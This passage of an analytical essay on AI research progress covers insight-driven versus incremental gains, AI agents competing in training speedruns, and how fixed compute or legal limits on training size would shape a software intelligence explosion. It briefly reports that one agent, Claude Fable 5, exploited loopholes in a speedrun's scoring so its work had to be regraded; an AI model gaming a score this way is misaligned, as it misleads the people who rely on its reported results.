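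The most unusual part of his scenario is his estimate that, after the new method first did something impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the figure in the millions. If ninety people could divide thirty person-years of work evenly, they would finish in four months, which would leave rivals very little time to respond. DeepSeek took about that long to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model.

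#### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes grants that a highly profitable technology rarely makes a sudden leap that could have come years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, a new baseball bat shape from 2025, and Bitcoin. These mostly support Christiano's rule, because few people were researching suitcases or bats.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better example. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for generations, and there is a million-dollar prize for solving it. As Byrnes says, their failure doesn't show that the proof must be complicated. But a mathematician can't claim the prize for half a proof, whereas a developer may be able to sell a half-finished learning algorithm. The example shows that a simple idea can be hard to find, which supports his first premise more than his claim that everything would come together quickly.

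#### Would weaker versions come first?

The best objection is that somebody would build a less efficient version before the one that fits on a graphics card. If that version needed 1,000 times as much compute, it would still take only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one two-hundredth of the compute used in the largest current runs. Companies with large data centres could therefore use it first, and it might already change the world. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, researchers would need three more years to get it onto one graphics card.

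A method with a simple core can also take a long time to find. One critic thinks a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, though researchers took many years to develop it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that evolution works step by step, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers who find a few of them should get a weaker but working system.

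Byrnes answers that a partial version of a new method might work and still do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would be impressed. Most of the research would be finished by the time the method overtook language models. On this view, the better existing systems become, the later people notice a new method and the more sudden its arrival looks.

But developers could combine the two methods. They could add a promising part to a language model and benefit early, as they did when they combined mixture of experts with the transformer. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the essential part and researchers already know about the others. He also expects that training a brain-like system to imitate human text would hinder it. Nobody can test either claim without knowing what the algorithm is.

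Evidence from Go gives some support to both sides. AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole human range in days, but Go programs as a group took many years to do so. The critic estimates that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute with AlphaGo Zero's method. A developer with a large data centre could supply that much at once if the method ran on one graphics card, but not if it were still an early, inefficient version.

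The critic gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little compute will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance that AI capability will jump by at least two years' worth of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. These are personal judgements, but it is reasonable that the second is higher, because such a jump could come from a new method on a large cluster, or from a late discovery, without any of Byrnes's more extreme assumptions.

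The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible and that researchers have more to find. It is much weaker evidence about how long the last stretch of research would take, and Byrnes doesn't base his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years on any measurement. His scenario is also hard to check in advance because he expects few warning signs. But he would be wrong about language models if they could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

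### Large steps and sudden rises

*Lumpiness* suggests that capability can jump without a large insight, and the transformer was a large insight that took effect gradually. Evidence about the sizes of past innovations therefore helps a forecaster choose between the rows of this table. To choose between the columns, the forecaster also needs to know whether the compute is already available, whether weaker versions work, and how close systems are to a threshold.

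| | Capability rises gradually | Capability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| A few large insights supply most of the gain | The transformer, as its advantage grew with compute | A transformer that nobody finds until 2023, or Byrnes's brain-like method |
| Many small steps supply most of the gain | The NanoGPT speedrun, with 77 records in under two years | A minor last part that makes a new design work, or small gains in reliability that suddenly make long tasks possible |

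## What changes if AI systems do the research?

AI developers increasingly research AI methods with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by writing and running code. If progress consists mostly of small changes, agents are well suited to take over this research, because a computer can often test a small change in minutes and score the result automatically. If progress depends on a few deep insights, thousands of quick experiments may achieve little unless agents can also have those insights. Where progress comes from therefore affects how likely a software intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems make self-accelerating progress on AI methods without more hardware.

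Small changes could be enough for large gains if agents never ran out of them. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. If it never rose, 230 such improvements would compound to a 10x gain for less than $600,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. METR doubts that the cost would stay flat for that long, and some of the savings would not carry over to large models.

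### What agents have found

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce improvements that people have already made, which is easier than research. In each of 19 tasks, the agent starts from one speedrun record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human speedup it recovers. The team made 6,840 runs with four models from early 2025. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. With detailed descriptions of the change, including pseudocode, the best averaged 46%. When the best agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, it reproduced none of the speedup by the third step. These agents struggled to carry out known changes, most of them small, so the results are weak evidence about whether agents can invent anything.

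Later agents have contributed to real records, and by April 2026 the speedrun's official history credited four jointly to an agent and a person. The changes included a faster way to compute the loss, better use of memory and an adjusted learning-rate schedule. One agent also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep. But most recent human records were no deeper, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

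In July METR tested six models on the 78th record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from cutting 60 steps from the schedule and giving the last stage a larger share of the remaining steps. GPT-5.5's best idea was a faster way of loading data. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

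METR explains the results with an apple-picking analogy. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, then finds almost nothing more however long it works. A person is slower but can climb. On this account, no single generation of agents can achieve the cheap 10x gain, and further progress has to come from people or better models.

Better models do seem to achieve more. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has tested agents on a version of the speedrun in which contestants try to reach the target loss in fewer training steps. Contestants may change only the optimizer, schedules, initial values and some other settings. The company reports in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps in May 2026, against a human record of 2,990. It and a second agent had made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The 2% lead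 partly reflects human work, because the team gave the agents the latest human records to improve on (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*).

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger test, with 153 runs by 18 models. By then the human record was 2,600 steps. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, cut the count from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 3,010 in its first day and to 2,726 after more than a week. If every step takes the same compute, that is a 1.21x gain, compared with 1.27x for the human record. Fable 5 kept improving for much longer than the apple-picking comparison would suggest, though it also started with more room for improvement than the agents in METR's test. The rules favour small changes, but a new optimizer as important as Muon would also have qualified. We can't tell from the step count alone whether Fable 5 had an idea of that kind.

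Fable 5 also beat the record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, by 7.6%, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Fable 5's main contribution was a downsampling technique, which reduces the detail the computer has to process. Downsampling is common in image processing, so this looks more like a clever adaptation than a new idea. Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the scoring, so people had to regrade its work to find the real gain.

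Two well-known systems propose changes, test them and keep whatever scores best. In AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, a language model suggests changes to programs, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. It has produced faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. In Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the prediction error falls. It can test nearly a hundred edits overnight. AlphaEvolve has also improved on known results in mathematics, and some of these improvements may count as new mathematical ideas. But a faster kernel is a small change to AI methods, and a search that keeps only immediate improvements will tend to discard ideas that perform worse at first.

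Anthropic reported the largest figure in June 2026, a speedup of about 52x on its own training-code task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that Anthropic's internal evaluation optimises a model on a CPU machine, without the specialised processors that developers normally use for training. The size of a speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so this figure can't be compared with a 1.5% gain on code that dozens of people had already tuned. An agent could also achieve a speedup like this by combining many known techniques.

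### Research without a score

All these tests give the agent a number to improve. A researcher looking for a deep insight often has no such number and must decide which question is worth asking, what would count as an answer and when to give up.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

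The reviewers rated the papers lower for quality, at 2 and 1 out of 4, than for originality, at 3 and 2. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. Automated reviewers criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

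Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. An ordinary conference paper is also far from a deep insight. But the failures are relevant to finding deep insights, because when a promising idea works badly at first, a researcher has to judge whether the idea or the experiment is at fault. An agent that abandons a hypothesis after a weak experiment would probably have dismissed some important ideas too.

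Some evidence suggests that agents' judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by its models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than directing all of it.

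Agents could also speed up the search for deep insights even if they have none themselves. After Parameter Golf, a competition to build small language models, OpenAI reported in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that agents had made speculative ideas much easier to prototype. That would help researchers find the few ideas that work if they have many unusual ones they never find time to try, but it would help much less if they lack good ideas. One speedrun contestant told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

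### Where testing is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to contribute most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a finished model less expensive to run. They expect agents to contribute less to new architectures, which are expensive to test. As a result, progress could be fast at first and then stall. If half of a model's training compute goes to a process agents can't improve, then eliminating all the other compute would only halve the total. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

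Data may be an important exception. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has remarked that improvements to data are easy to test automatically. An agent can filter a text collection in a new way, train a small model on the result and compare test scores. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data gave small models a larger gain than better recipes did, so agents could make a lot of progress here even if they never have a deep insight. But an agent that optimises data for a few tests may mainly raise scores on those tests, and a filter that helps a small model can hold back a large one. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably gives a one-time boost. They are more optimistic about data for post-training, since AI systems could help design new tasks that can be scored automatically.

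### If compute stays fixed

Much of the transformer's gain over the LSTM appeared only as developers used more compute. Past progress is therefore a doubtful guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed.

Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate the total gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025. The gain was 21,400x (about 3.5x a year) with compute growing as it did, but only 155x (1.9x a year) with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155x came from the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a modern transformer is about 90x as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, which leaves less than 2x for all other improvements over the eight years.

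On one reading, research without more compute can therefore deliver much less than past gains suggest. A million AI agents with a fixed amount of compute would be trying to speed up a process that was already slow.

On the other reading, a few past steps are weak evidence about the next one. Forethought imagines that each level of compute opens up a new pool of possible improvements. Developers have only recently reached today's compute budgets, so they have had little time to explore what works best at this scale. Fixing compute at 10²⁷ FLOP would leave agents with a very different pool from the one researchers had at 10¹⁸, and fixing it at 10³² might make many more improvements available. Forethought concludes that dependence on scale could reasonably make someone either more or less confident in a software intelligence explosion.

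The first reading has stronger support because it rests on measurements, even if they involve long extrapolations. The second is mostly a reason to be uncertain, since nobody knows whether the new pools are richer than the old ones. It should widen a forecast in both directions more than it raises the central estimate.

#### When methods outrun compute

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with a simple formula:

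C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of methods, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better methods raise capability only until A reaches T. The units are arbitrary.

| Compute (T) | Methods (A) | Capability (C) | Apparent efficiency (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

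Researchers make methods ten times better between the second and third rows but see no gain. The gain appears between the third and fourth rows, when ten times more compute makes the same methods look ten times more efficient, even though researchers discover nothing new. An observer who divided capability by compute would therefore credit the research to the later period instead of the earlier one.

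This affects whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. In their main calculation, which does not use this formula, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it could if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect per point to grow as models improve. The 15% threshold also assumes that better methods raise capability as much as extra compute does. In the extreme case, once methods get ahead of compute, no increase in research productivity would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

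Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason not to treat the extreme case as a forecast. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that nobody could afford to use, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people and agents would have more reason to try to get more out of the compute they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

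The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this. Contestants look for whatever works on a small model, and the compute such a model needs has fallen by about 1.6x a year since GPT-2. That is much faster than Forethought's comparison would suggest for the period after the transformer was introduced. But the contestants took many of their techniques from a field whose budgets were growing rapidly, so the speedrun doesn't show how long progress would last if everyone's compute stayed fixed.

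Fixed compute would also limit the experiments. In METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, whereas the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, and better agents would waste less. Still, replacing judgement with large numbers of trials would use a lot of compute that is also needed for other work.

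Agents could sometimes use small experiments to find a method whose gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's steeper slope in models that took no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. An agent could test each new idea at several small sizes and look for a steeper slope, instead of keeping only the changes that help immediately. This approach would miss an idea that shows no advantage until the model is very large, and a slope that is steep at small sizes might flatten at larger ones.

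#### What it means for limits on AI

Forethought argues that if progress in AI methods continues to depend on scale, a legal limit on the size of training runs would work better than its supporters expect. One proposed international agreement would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research, because its authors assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. At the slower rate of 1.9x a year, it would match a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the case for restricting research would be weaker.

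The opposite policy, letting compute grow while trying to slow research, would work less well because scale-dependent methods become easier to find as compute budgets grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers would have looked for different methods if compute had been limited. If so, Forethought's argument is weaker, and a limit on compute would also encourage people and their AI agents to find ways around it.
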